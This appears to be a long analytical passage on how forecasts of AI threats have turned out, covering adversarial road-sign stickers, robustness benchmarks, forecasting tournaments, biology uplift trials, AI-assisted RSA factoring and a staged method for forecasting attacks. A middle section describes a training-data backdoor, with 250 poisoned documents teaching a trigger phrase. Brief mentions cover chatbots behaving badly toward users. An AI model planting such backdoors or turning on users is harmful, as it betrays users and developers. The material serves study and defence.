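Gilmer and his coauthors also describe a warning sign, hardness inversion, that applies to the July 2017 experiment. It occurs when a model seems to resist a stronger attacker better than a weaker one. Someone who knows the model can do anything an outsider can, so this result usually means that the stronger attack was badly designed. At 1.5 meters, YOLO detected 29% of the signs altered with the fast gradient sign method to fool YOLO itself, but only 7% of those altered with the same method to fool a different model. The second group had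 only 30 signs, and they weren't the same signs as in the first, so the gap may be partly chance. Still, it suggested that a better attack on YOLO was available.

The skeptical papers had also tested attacks that nobody had designed to overcome the obstacle in question. Their results were accurate for those attacks but did not predict later ones, because attackers can design around an obstacle once they know about it. The stop-sign researchers based their caveat on similar evidence, but it held up because the words "as-is" limited it to attacks that had not been redesigned.

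The form of a claim may therefore matter more than its subject. A single success refutes the claim that nobody can fool a detector, and thousands of researchers can try, but almost nothing they do could refute the claim that certain stickers would "most likely" fail on existing cars. Technical claims about degree also lasted fairly well. In October 2017, the Illinois group thought that a pattern that fools a detector only occasionally was more likely to exist than one that works from everywhere, and the first printed signs, in December, worked only occasionally. The group's December finding that physical signs need large, visible changes has also held up in the subsequent road-sign experiments described above.

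People who thought attacks were easy were right about some things and wrong about others. Kurakin and his coauthors claimed in 2016 that attackers wouldn't need access to the model, and that claim has held up very well. Some of the least accurate warnings were about products and attackers. Bitdefender wrote in August 2017 that anyone with a decent printer could apparently hack a self-driving car, and Car Throttle's writer was sure that criminals "can and will" get into a car's computer. More than nine years later, there is no known case of a criminal making a self-driving car misread a sign with computed stickers. In this small record, people underestimated what researchers would achieve but expected attacks on products too soon.

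Claims about products may also have lasted partly because so few people tested them. Seven years passed between the stop-sign stickers and the first test on several commercial cars, in which two of the attacks fooled one car every time. If someone had run that test in 2018, the claim that real cars would resist attacks might now have a worse or better reputation.

Another weakness of claims about motives is that they depend on conditions that can change. Biggio and Roli describe how spammers first got past text filters with simple changes of wording, then in 2005 began putting their messages inside pictures. Defenders blocked known pictures and used software to read text in images, so spammers added random noise to their pictures to confuse the software. At each stage, someone could truthfully have said that spammers did not need anything more elaborate. Similarly, the argument that nobody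 will compute a sticker while it is easier to knock over the sign holds only as long as knocking over the sign gets attackers what they want.

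## How have later forecasts about AI threats turned out?

Since 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI systems would be able to do, but in one contest they overestimated how quickly defenses against adversarial examples would improve. The 2017 skeptics had also underestimated what researchers would achieve, whereas the contest forecasters overestimated it. Some forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were too high and others too low. Most of these forecasts are easier to score than the remarks of 2015 to 2018 because they included numbers and dates.

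### Slower progress on defenses

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at the University of California, Berkeley, started a contest to predict the best published score on each of four benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). The group recruited 60 to 70 forecasters through the prediction platform Hypermind and offered $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. The first forecasts were for June 30, 2022.

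Three of the benchmarks measured capability. The fourth measured robustness, defined as the share of small images in the CIFAR-10 dataset that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Hard mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on specialized subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
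| Something Something v2 | Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | Robustness to small perturbations | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% credible intervals, the ranges that should contain the right answer nine times out of ten. The other two results were inside the intervals, though some way from the middle. The forecasters' timing on MATH was off by about three years, since they had expected a score of 52% in 2025.

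These figures are a little unfair to the forecasters. The record MATH score came out on the day the forecasts resolved, so the forecasts would have looked much better if the deadline had been one day earlier. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range forecasters could give on some questions. But Steinhardt had paid a second group of forecasters, who worked without that limit, to predict the MATH score for 2026. The 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast.

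The robustness forecast missed by less than four points. One miss that small is weak evidence, and the later scores are more informative. Researchers passed 70.4% in 2023, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which then raised the record to 74%. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gave the best score as 75.28%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the 74% model first, but the two scores are only about a point apart. The robustness record therefore rose by about 9 points in four years, while the record on MATH had risen by 43 points in one year.

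Part of the reason may be that fewer people are trying. Bunzel lists 98 defended models for this test, none published after 2024. The problem also looks hard in itself. Bartoldson and colleagues trained classifiers of many sizes on varying amounts of data and used the results to predict how far the same methods could go. They estimated that robustness would level off near 90%, and that reaching it would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about a billion times as many as they used to train their best model.

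They also estimated from a small test that people would label only about 90% of the altered pictures correctly, because the attack had changed the rest so much that their original labels no longer fitted. A score of 75% is therefore closer to the real ceiling than it seems, though still well short of it.

Even the best defense makes a model less accurate on unaltered pictures. Bunzel found that the model with 75.28% accuracy under attack labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. If every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and all errors are equally harmful, the defended model makes fewer mistakes only when attacks make up more than about 7% of inputs.

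*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, says that AI safety researchers had often assumed robustness would come naturally as systems became more capable and general. The article's main evidence against this assumption came from the board game Go. Researchers trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. The opponent won 97% of its games against KataGo, and training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

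Go was a good test because Go programs are built to beat opponents who are trying to beat them. But KataGo can only play Go, and the article acknowledged that more general systems might prove robust and that greater capability often helps somewhat. So far, greater capability hasn't helped enough, since attacks built on open models still often fooled the leading commercial models in 2026.

### Faster progress on capabilities

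In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of the 169 participants, some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate or disease, and the rest were "superforecasters", who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. By 2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported how the participants had done.

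The table shows the probabilities that the two groups had given to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY is a reading comprehension test.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI performs at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

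A forecaster who gives a 2.3% chance to something that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. But the four questions aren't independent. Language models improved faster than expected, which explains most of the results in the table.

The jump on MATH should have been less of a surprise by the time forecasts closed. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that participants could revise their forecasts until October 31, 2022, four months after the jump. It also reports that only five to nine AI specialists answered the tournament's questions about when advanced AI would arrive. If equally few answered the benchmark questions, the experts' better forecasts came from only a handful of people.

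The tournament's participants overestimated progress in some technologies outside AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as the machines actually did. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The typical participant did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue.

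Not all AI forecasts have been too low. Open Philanthropy's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reported that forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, showed no overall tendency to over- or underestimate AI progress, although they were only slightly better than chance.

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters when a language model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test measures the ability to fix problems in laboratory procedures, a capability that worries biosecurity experts. Most of those surveyed said after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025.

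*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists averaged 22.1% on the test's questions in their own specialties, even with internet access, while o3 scored 43.8% on the test. An earlier model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, had already beaten the median virologist, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*.

That was a lower standard than the best team's performance, but a model had met it before the survey took place. So the experts were partly wrong about what models could already do. They could have corrected much of that error by testing existing models, which takes far less foresight than predicting the next five years.

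Another group of forecasters predicted AI capabilities in 2025 much more accurately. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers to predict several AI indicators for the end of that year, and 421 people replied. Half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were not typical of the public or even of AI researchers. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, published the results with the survey's organizers.

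| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's result) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

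The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks and too high on one. By far the largest miss was on Cybench, the only one that measures skill at breaking into computer systems. Epoch AI suggested two reasons, based on written explanations from a few dozen respondents. Some respondents relied on how hard the benchmark looked and did not extend the existing trend. Others thought that companies would keep quiet about high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts unwelcome attention. If many respondents thought this, part of the miss came from misjudging what companies would publish rather than what their models could do.

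### Does a larger model need more poison?

Some beliefs about threats are implicit forecasts. One concerned data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in a model's training data so that the model learns something its makers don't want. Researchers usually described the attacker's strength as a *share* of the training data, such as 0.1%. If the share needed for an attack stays the same, poisoning becomes harder as models grow, because larger models are trained on more text. An attacker who needs 0.1% has to plant 12 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in a training set of 12 billion, but 260 million in a set of 260 billion.

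An experiment with a single model size and a fixed amount of training data can't show whether an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the data, because doubling the number also doubles the share. Researchers have to vary the size of the training set to separate the two.

In October 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported doing so. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began like ordinary text, continued with a short trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. The attack succeeded if the trained model produced gibberish whenever the phrase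 appeared and wrote normally otherwise.

The attack was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents but worked on all four model sizes with 250. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text and repeated every run with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest model's training set and about 0.0035% in the smallest model's.

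The likely explanation is that the trigger phrase appeared almost nowhere else in the training data. A model trained on 250 examples of the phrase, always followed by gibberish, learns to produce gibberish after it, and billions of sentences without the phrase don't weaken that association. If this is right, ordinary text would do much more to counteract an attempt to change how a model handles a common word or topic.

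This result overturned the assumption only for the attack and model sizes the researchers tested. Leading commercial models have far more than 13 billion parameters. The attack also only made models write gibberish, which is simple and fairly harmless, and the researchers said it was unclear whether a similar number of documents could make a model write insecure code or ignore its safeguards. An attacker must still get the documents past the company's filters and into the training data, and their effect must persist through later training. Writing 250 documents takes an afternoon, so these obstacles now matter more than the quantity of text.

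### From test scores to the real world

A language model that can answer a virologist's questions might still not help a beginner much in a laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit, tested this in 2025 with 153 novices who had eight weeks to complete three basic tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use several language models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

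Before the trial's results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people what share of each group would complete all three tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). The trial's planners had made their own assumptions, which they later published in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
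|---|---|---|
| The trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| 17 virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters all expected the models to help a good deal, but the models made no measurable difference to how many people finished. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the furthest off. Parry and colleagues warn that the groups of forecasters were too small for firm conclusions about who predicts better.

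Few people in the trial succeeded, about 5 of 76 in one group and 4 of 77 in the other. With so few successes, the true success rate for novices with language models could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%. That range is well below the median forecast of 27%, but it is consistent with a modest benefit from the models or none. The planners also found that the models had some effect on how far novices got through the individual steps, which the count of finishers doesn't measure. The result applies to models from mid-2025, which later ones have surpassed.

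The forecasts in these two biology studies were wrong in opposite directions. In the first, most people expected a model to match the best virologists on a written test at least five years later than one did. In the second, the median forecaster expected about five times as many beginners with language models to finish the laboratory tasks as did. Correcting only the first error, by assuming that models with good test scores would make amateurs capable, would have made the second error worse.

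The outcome of a forecast about risk can also depend on who judges it. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the level would rise from low to medium for cybersecurity, and a 65% chance for autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act without human control. For help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the median chance of a rise from medium to high was 30%. All three levels went up. The average Brier score for these median forecasts is 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% every time.

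Epoch AI counted the forecast on the weapons question as a clear underestimate, because it judged that GPT-5.2 could give people with little training meaningful help. Active Site's trial found no such benefit when it compared the share of novices who finished. Both findings can be right, since GPT-5.2 is newer than the models in the trial and the trial's tasks were only part of what a weapon would require. But a company may also raise a risk level as a precaution. The survey question was about OpenAI's assessment of its models, so the answer could be yes without anyone being harmed.

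The same respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated public concern about AI. They predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Forecasts sometimes overestimate AI capabilities. A well-known example is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In early 2026 its authors graded their predictions for 2025. They concluded that the things they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the events they had described were on schedule. They calculated the 65% by averaging within categories first, because 7 of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing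 power. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, a leading company's model becomes a good hacker in late 2025 as a side effect of learning to write code. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic attributed this to general improvements in coding and reasoning, and gave access to only about 40 organizations. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by a forecaster who had contributed more cautious estimates to the original project, called the parallels unnerving. The forecaster also admitted that a scenario is hard to score. It contains hundreds of details, and readers notice the ones that come true.

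The prediction about hacking capability came true within a few months of the date in the scenario. A prediction about how models would behave in public was less accurate. The scenario included no further incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. But in July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The authors accept that this may count against their prediction, though users had partly provoked Grok.

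Forecasts of the gravest harms can hardly be scored. The experts in the virology study put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028, or 1.5% if models matched the best virologists. A 2028 without such an epidemic would barely favor either estimate, since they imply a 99.7% and a 98.5% chance of that outcome. A good record on shorter-term questions doesn't settle whom to believe either. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the long-term risks to humanity.

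## How should a forecast of an AI threat be made now?

A forecaster can avoid the most common mistakes of 2017 by splitting a threat into stages and giving each stage its own probability and deadline. The forecast should also list the obstacles the attacker faces and what would remove them. Anyone can then see afterwards which numbers were wrong, though this method won't make them accurate.

### Four stages

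Someone may show an attack with full access to the model or without it, make it work on a product that people use, or cause harm with it. Researchers can often find out whether an attack works with full access, and whether it works without it, with a computer and a few weeks of work. To test the attack on a product, they need the product, preferably in several versions. Whether anyone causes harm depends on what criminals decide to do, and the public finds out only if somebody notices and reports it.

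A single statement can forecast one stage much better than another. The October 2017 statement by Lu and colleagues was a good forecast about commercial cars but a terrible one about detectors.

Attackers don't have to go through the stages in order. Spammers were getting past filters long before anyone computed a perturbation, and the criminals who took $77 million from a Chinese tax system used deepfakes and stolen photographs. A forecast of harm therefore has to specify the method of attack. A bank that worries about fraud by any method needs a separate forecast, which should probably start from the bank's fraud statistics.

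### The obstacle, and how hard anyone has tried

Distance and a detector's imprecise bounding boxes were real obstacles in 2017, but researchers soon overcame both by computing patterns that worked across many positions. A forecaster who had written down the assumption that attackers would not optimize for distance would have seen how weak the basis for the forecast was.

Other obstacles are harder to design around. If a car remembers signs, an attacker has to fool it at every moment, and learning more about the car doesn't remove that requirement. Attackers are also deterred by having easier crimes available, but this obstacle can disappear gradually as companies fix their ordinary security problems, so the forecaster will have no single event to prompt a revision.

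"No one has shown it" is evidence only to the extent that people have tried. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that an attack exists or doesn't, and that a competent team would find an existing attack one time in five. After n failed attempts, the probability that the attack exists is

0.8ⁿ / (0.8ⁿ + 1)

One team's failure lowers the probability from 50% to 44%, five failures lower it to 25%, and twenty lower it to about 1%. This assumes that the teams try different things, because twenty teams that all run the same unsuitable attack learn about as much as one team would.

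Outsiders usually don't know n. After Anthropic used AI to look for weaknesses in lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers, a new panel of cryptographers assessed the results in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The panel asked AI companies to publish their failures as well: what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort went into each. Anthropic had reported finding no better attack of any kind on unstructured lattices, one branch of these methods. The panel counted that, together with some supporting theory, as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. The strength of that evidence depends on how much effort went into the search, which is why the panel asked companies to report it.

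### Turning past lags into a probability

The early judgments that failed lasted between five days and about two years, and some others have stood for eight or nine. If an event is equally likely in every month until it happens, and m is the median lag for similar events, the chance that it happens within time t is

P = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

With a median lag of two years, that gives 29% within one year and 50% within two. With a median of two months, it gives 98% within a year.

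An event that has never happened has no lag to put into the formula. A rough alternative estimates the chance that it will happen in the next t years as t / (T + t), where T is the number of years that have passed without it. This treats every possible yearly rate as equally likely beforehand. In about nine years, there has been no known crime using computed stickers against a self-driving car, so the estimate for the next two years is 2 / (9 + 2), or 18%. For most of those nine years, nobody had a reliable attack on commercial cars, so the lack of crimes is weak evidence of what criminals would do with one.

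Adversarial examples may also be a poor reference class (the set of past cases a forecaster treats as similar). Researchers found weaknesses in almost every image classifier they examined, experiments were cheap, and a successful attack earned them a publication. Serious flaws in established encryption are rarer, and a government that finds one has reasons to keep it secret. A forecaster who applies the lags seen with image classifiers to encryption will therefore expect breaks too soon and expect to hear about them too quickly.

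This objection is a good reason to give the lags little weight when the threat is very different, and to check them against cases from the threat's own field. The objection doesn't affect the argument for separate stages, because a demonstration and a crime are different events in any field.

### A worked case

Imagine that researchers with a copy of an open model have altered a product photograph so that an AI shopping agent buys the wrong item. A forecaster wants to know how likely it is that someone will commit fraud this way within two years. The numbers here are only illustrations:

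- The chance that someone makes the attack work without access to the model is 0.8.
- If that happens, the chance that it works on a shopping agent on the market is 0.3.
- If both happen, the chance of a documented fraud is 0.2.

The deadline is the same for all three, so the chance of fraud by then is

0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.048

or about 5%.

Because fraud is so unlikely, a forecaster may wrongly conclude that the attack probably won't work without access to the model either. Giving that stage a probability of 0.048 instead of the correct 0.8 raises the expected Brier score from 0.16 to about 0.73. The opposite mistake is to give fraud a probability of 0.8 because the attack will almost certainly work in a laboratory, which raises the expected score from 0.05 to 0.61. Both mistakes add the same penalty, 0.57, because both forecasts are off by the same amount. But the first leaves a company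 unprepared for the demonstration, while the second may lead it to spend heavily on preventing a crime that will probably not occur.

Because the inputs are multiplied, doubling any of them doubles the result. But they aren't equally uncertain, and 0.8 has little room to rise. The table changes one input at a time, within ranges a reasonable person might defend.

| Input | Range | Chance of fraud |
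|---|---|---|
| Works without access | 0.6 to 0.95 | 3.6% to 5.7% |
| Works on products | 0.1 to 0.6 | 1.6% to 9.6% |
| Leads to fraud | 0.05 to 0.5 | 1.2% to 12% |
| All three | All low to all high | 0.3% to 28.5% |

Most of the uncertainty in a forecast comes from products and criminals, about which there is the least evidence. A test on ten commercial agents could change the forecast far more than another paper on transfer between models would.

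The forecaster can use the same arithmetic to update the forecast when news arrives. If someone makes the attack work without access next month, the chance of fraud rises only from 4.8% to 6%. If the attack then works on a commercial agent, the chance rises to 20%. If the same news came a month before the deadline, the probabilities of the remaining steps would have to be lower, because criminals would have less time.

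### When the stages depend on one another

Multiplying the probabilities of each stage is correct only if each one is estimated assuming the earlier stages succeeded. It's easy to estimate them separately instead, which ignores anything that makes all the stages easier at once.

Suppose there is an even chance that attackers will soon have cheap, skilled AI help. With it, the three probabilities are 0.95, 0.5 and 0.35. Without it, they are 0.65, 0.1 and 0.05. The averages are exactly the 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 used above, but the chance of fraud is now

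(0.95 × 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.1 × 0.05) / 2 ≈ 0.085

This is nearly twice the earlier result. Passing a stage is also evidence about which scenario is true. Once the attack has worked on a commercial agent, attackers probably have the help, so the chance of fraud should be 31% instead of 20%. When one cause could affect several stages, writing out two or three scenarios is safer than guessing a single number for each stage.

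### Do old lags still apply when AI agents do the work?

Records for breaking RSA suggest that some of them don't. RSA is an encryption method that relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a much larger one. Cryptographers measure progress in breaking it by factoring published challenge numbers. In February 2020, a team factored one that was 829 bits long. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that this took the equivalent of roughly 2,700 years on a single processor core, with the work spread across tens of thousands of machines over a few months.

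That 829-bit record stood for six and a half years. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition announced the factors of an 862-bit number, as *New RSA number factored* reported. Sixteen days later, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gave the factors of an 896-bit number, which Weis had used Claude to find. By the standard formula, the 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work to factor as the 829-bit one.

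The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors (GPUs) and didn't discover a new way to factor. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks these records, calls the result faster engineering, not a mathematical break, and estimates that the September 19 record took about 30 GPU-years. The wait had been long partly because the work required skilled programming that nobody had publicly done, and agents made that programming much easier.

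They reduced the other obstacle, the amount of calculation, much less. The website estimates that a 1,024-bit number needs about 30 times as much work as the record, or some 900 GPU-years. The 2,048 GPUs that Weis used at the peak could do that in a little over five months. A 2,048-bit number, the size in common use, needs about 35 billion times as much work as the record. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, likewise judged a number of that size out of reach of ordinary computers.

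A forecaster should ask how much of an old lag was spent on programming. Nobody recorded how the researchers divided their time, but suppose that 6 of the 22 months before an altered sign fooled a commercial car went into programming, and the rest into finding cars, getting permission and driving around. Agents that program ten times as fast would shorten that lag only to about 17 months. If six weeks of a two-month lag were programming, the same agents would cut it to a little over three weeks. Laboratory stages should therefore speed up more than product stages, unless the product is software that an agent can test.

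METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures what agents can do by their time horizon, which is the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long those tasks take skilled people. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued for the two years of the shopping-agent forecast, the horizon would grow about a hundredfold, to 2,700 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. Anyone who assumes that attackers will work at the speed of 2017 is implicitly assuming that this growth won't matter.

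The horizons are less precise than they seem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a plausible error in the human task times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With an error of that size, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, but the doubling time matters more for forecasting lags.

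Most of these gains are on tasks whose results a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and that its staff considered none of them useful. Many attacks are easy to check, because a computer can test whether an altered picture fools the model. Choosing a victim and moving the stolen money without getting caught take more judgment. Even so, agents may weaken the old argument that real attackers guess because computing an attack takes them too long, so a low rate of incidents before 2026 is a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

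Forecasters can also react too strongly to one surprise. In early 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year. About a month later, a new model reached roughly 12 hours, and Cotra wrote *i underestimated ai capabilities again*. In November, METR reported 27 hours, which is close to the original forecast. METR had changed its tasks by then, so this isn't a clean test, but it's a good reason to keep the old forecast alongside the revised one.

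### Two open questions about encryption

On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency and two other US cybersecurity offices disclosed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption systems now in use. They also made an official forecast of sorts, writing that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the flaws are in the underlying mathematics. A forecaster who had concluded from the September records that AI speeds up only the engineering would have had to revise that conclusion within three months.

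The official judgment covers less than it seems to once the threat is split into stages. Someone has already found the weaknesses, but it is still unknown whether somebody else will find them, whether anyone can turn them into a practical attack on a real system, and whether anyone will use such an attack to do harm. The judgment also gives no date for "immediate," and "widespread" would exclude a break that exposed a single embassy. To make a forecast that can be scored, an expert might predict whether, by December 2028, anyone will publicly decrypt data or forge a signature by exploiting a mathematical weakness in a system that was widely used in December 2026.

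The obstacle is hard to assess from outside. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the NSA didn't name the algorithms, and that the two companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Given the secrecy, that absence is weaker evidence against a successful attack than it would be for image classifiers, where a successful attack usually led to a paper.

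CIRG's assessment of Anthropic's lattice results, which are unrelated to those weaknesses, comes closer to a staged forecast. Anthropic's models had found a new way for a quantum computer to attack *structured* lattices, on which NIST bases several of its new standards. The panel expected the attack to improve in the near future, and considered separately whether any improvement would make the standards easier to break.

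It also explained the obstacle: the attack's advantage grows with the size of each structured component, but the two affected standards keep that size at 256 and become stronger by adding more components. At present, even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version, and the attack needs vastly more computation than older ones that are already impractical. To remove the obstacle, someone would have to find a variant that needs little computation at size 256 and also build a large quantum computer. The panel left out only dates and probabilities. A published improvement within a year seems likely, because the results are public and cryptographers have strong reasons to work on them, but a practical break by then seems very unlikely.

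### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They warn of harm from systems that nobody has managed to align, but both forecasts are of capability, and harm would be a further stage with its own probability.

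AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would also beat top AI researchers, so the second milestone can't come before the first. If "probably" means 70%, and superhuman AI researchers do arrive by the end of 2027, the chance that the broader milestone also arrives by then is between 0.35 / 0.7 and 0.65 / 0.7, or 50% to 93%. The forecasters therefore expect a lag of months at most between the two. Nothing in the 2015 to 2018 record resembles that, and the forecast depends on AI itself shortening the lag.

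Much of it rests on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which the forecasters took to mean a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone (2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.7). The low end of METR's range would give 1.2. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they felt "somewhat more confident" in their forecasts. Even under their most aggressive model, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

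A miss like this should also reduce trust in the model. Suppose someone was 90% sure that the model was sound, and thought such a speed-up had a 30% chance of happening if it wasn't. After seeing the speed-up, that person should be only about 55% sure. Yet one of the methods behind the new forecast keeps the August model and discards the simulated futures that don't match METR's estimate. This method gives the earliest date of all, a median of February 2027, though the date moved later when the forecasters also required a match with a slower speed-up in May. Simpler methods gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but several of them use data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears.

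Outsiders can't check the observation well either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded from the same assessment that METR had observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Judgment may still be one, since the models failed to design a useful evaluation for METR. If METR's staff start to find AI-designed evaluations useful, one of the better reasons for doubting the forecast will be gone.

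The condition about a slowdown needs to be defined before the deadline. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relayed a November report that Anthropic had delayed training its next model and introduced a two-week wait for AI self-improvement. If no superhuman researcher appears in 2027, readers will disagree about whether the forecast was wrong or should be discarded because these measures were a substantial slowdown.

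### Acting before the forecast is reliable

Defenders often can't wait for better numbers. If acting now would prevent the whole loss, it's worthwhile whenever the probability multiplied by the loss is greater than the cost of acting. At the worked case's probability of 4.8%, the loss has to be at least 21 times the cost. The required multiple is about 330 at the bottom of the table's range and less than 4 at the top. A company that stands to lose a thousand times what protection costs should therefore act at any probability in that range, whether the true figure is 1% or 20%.

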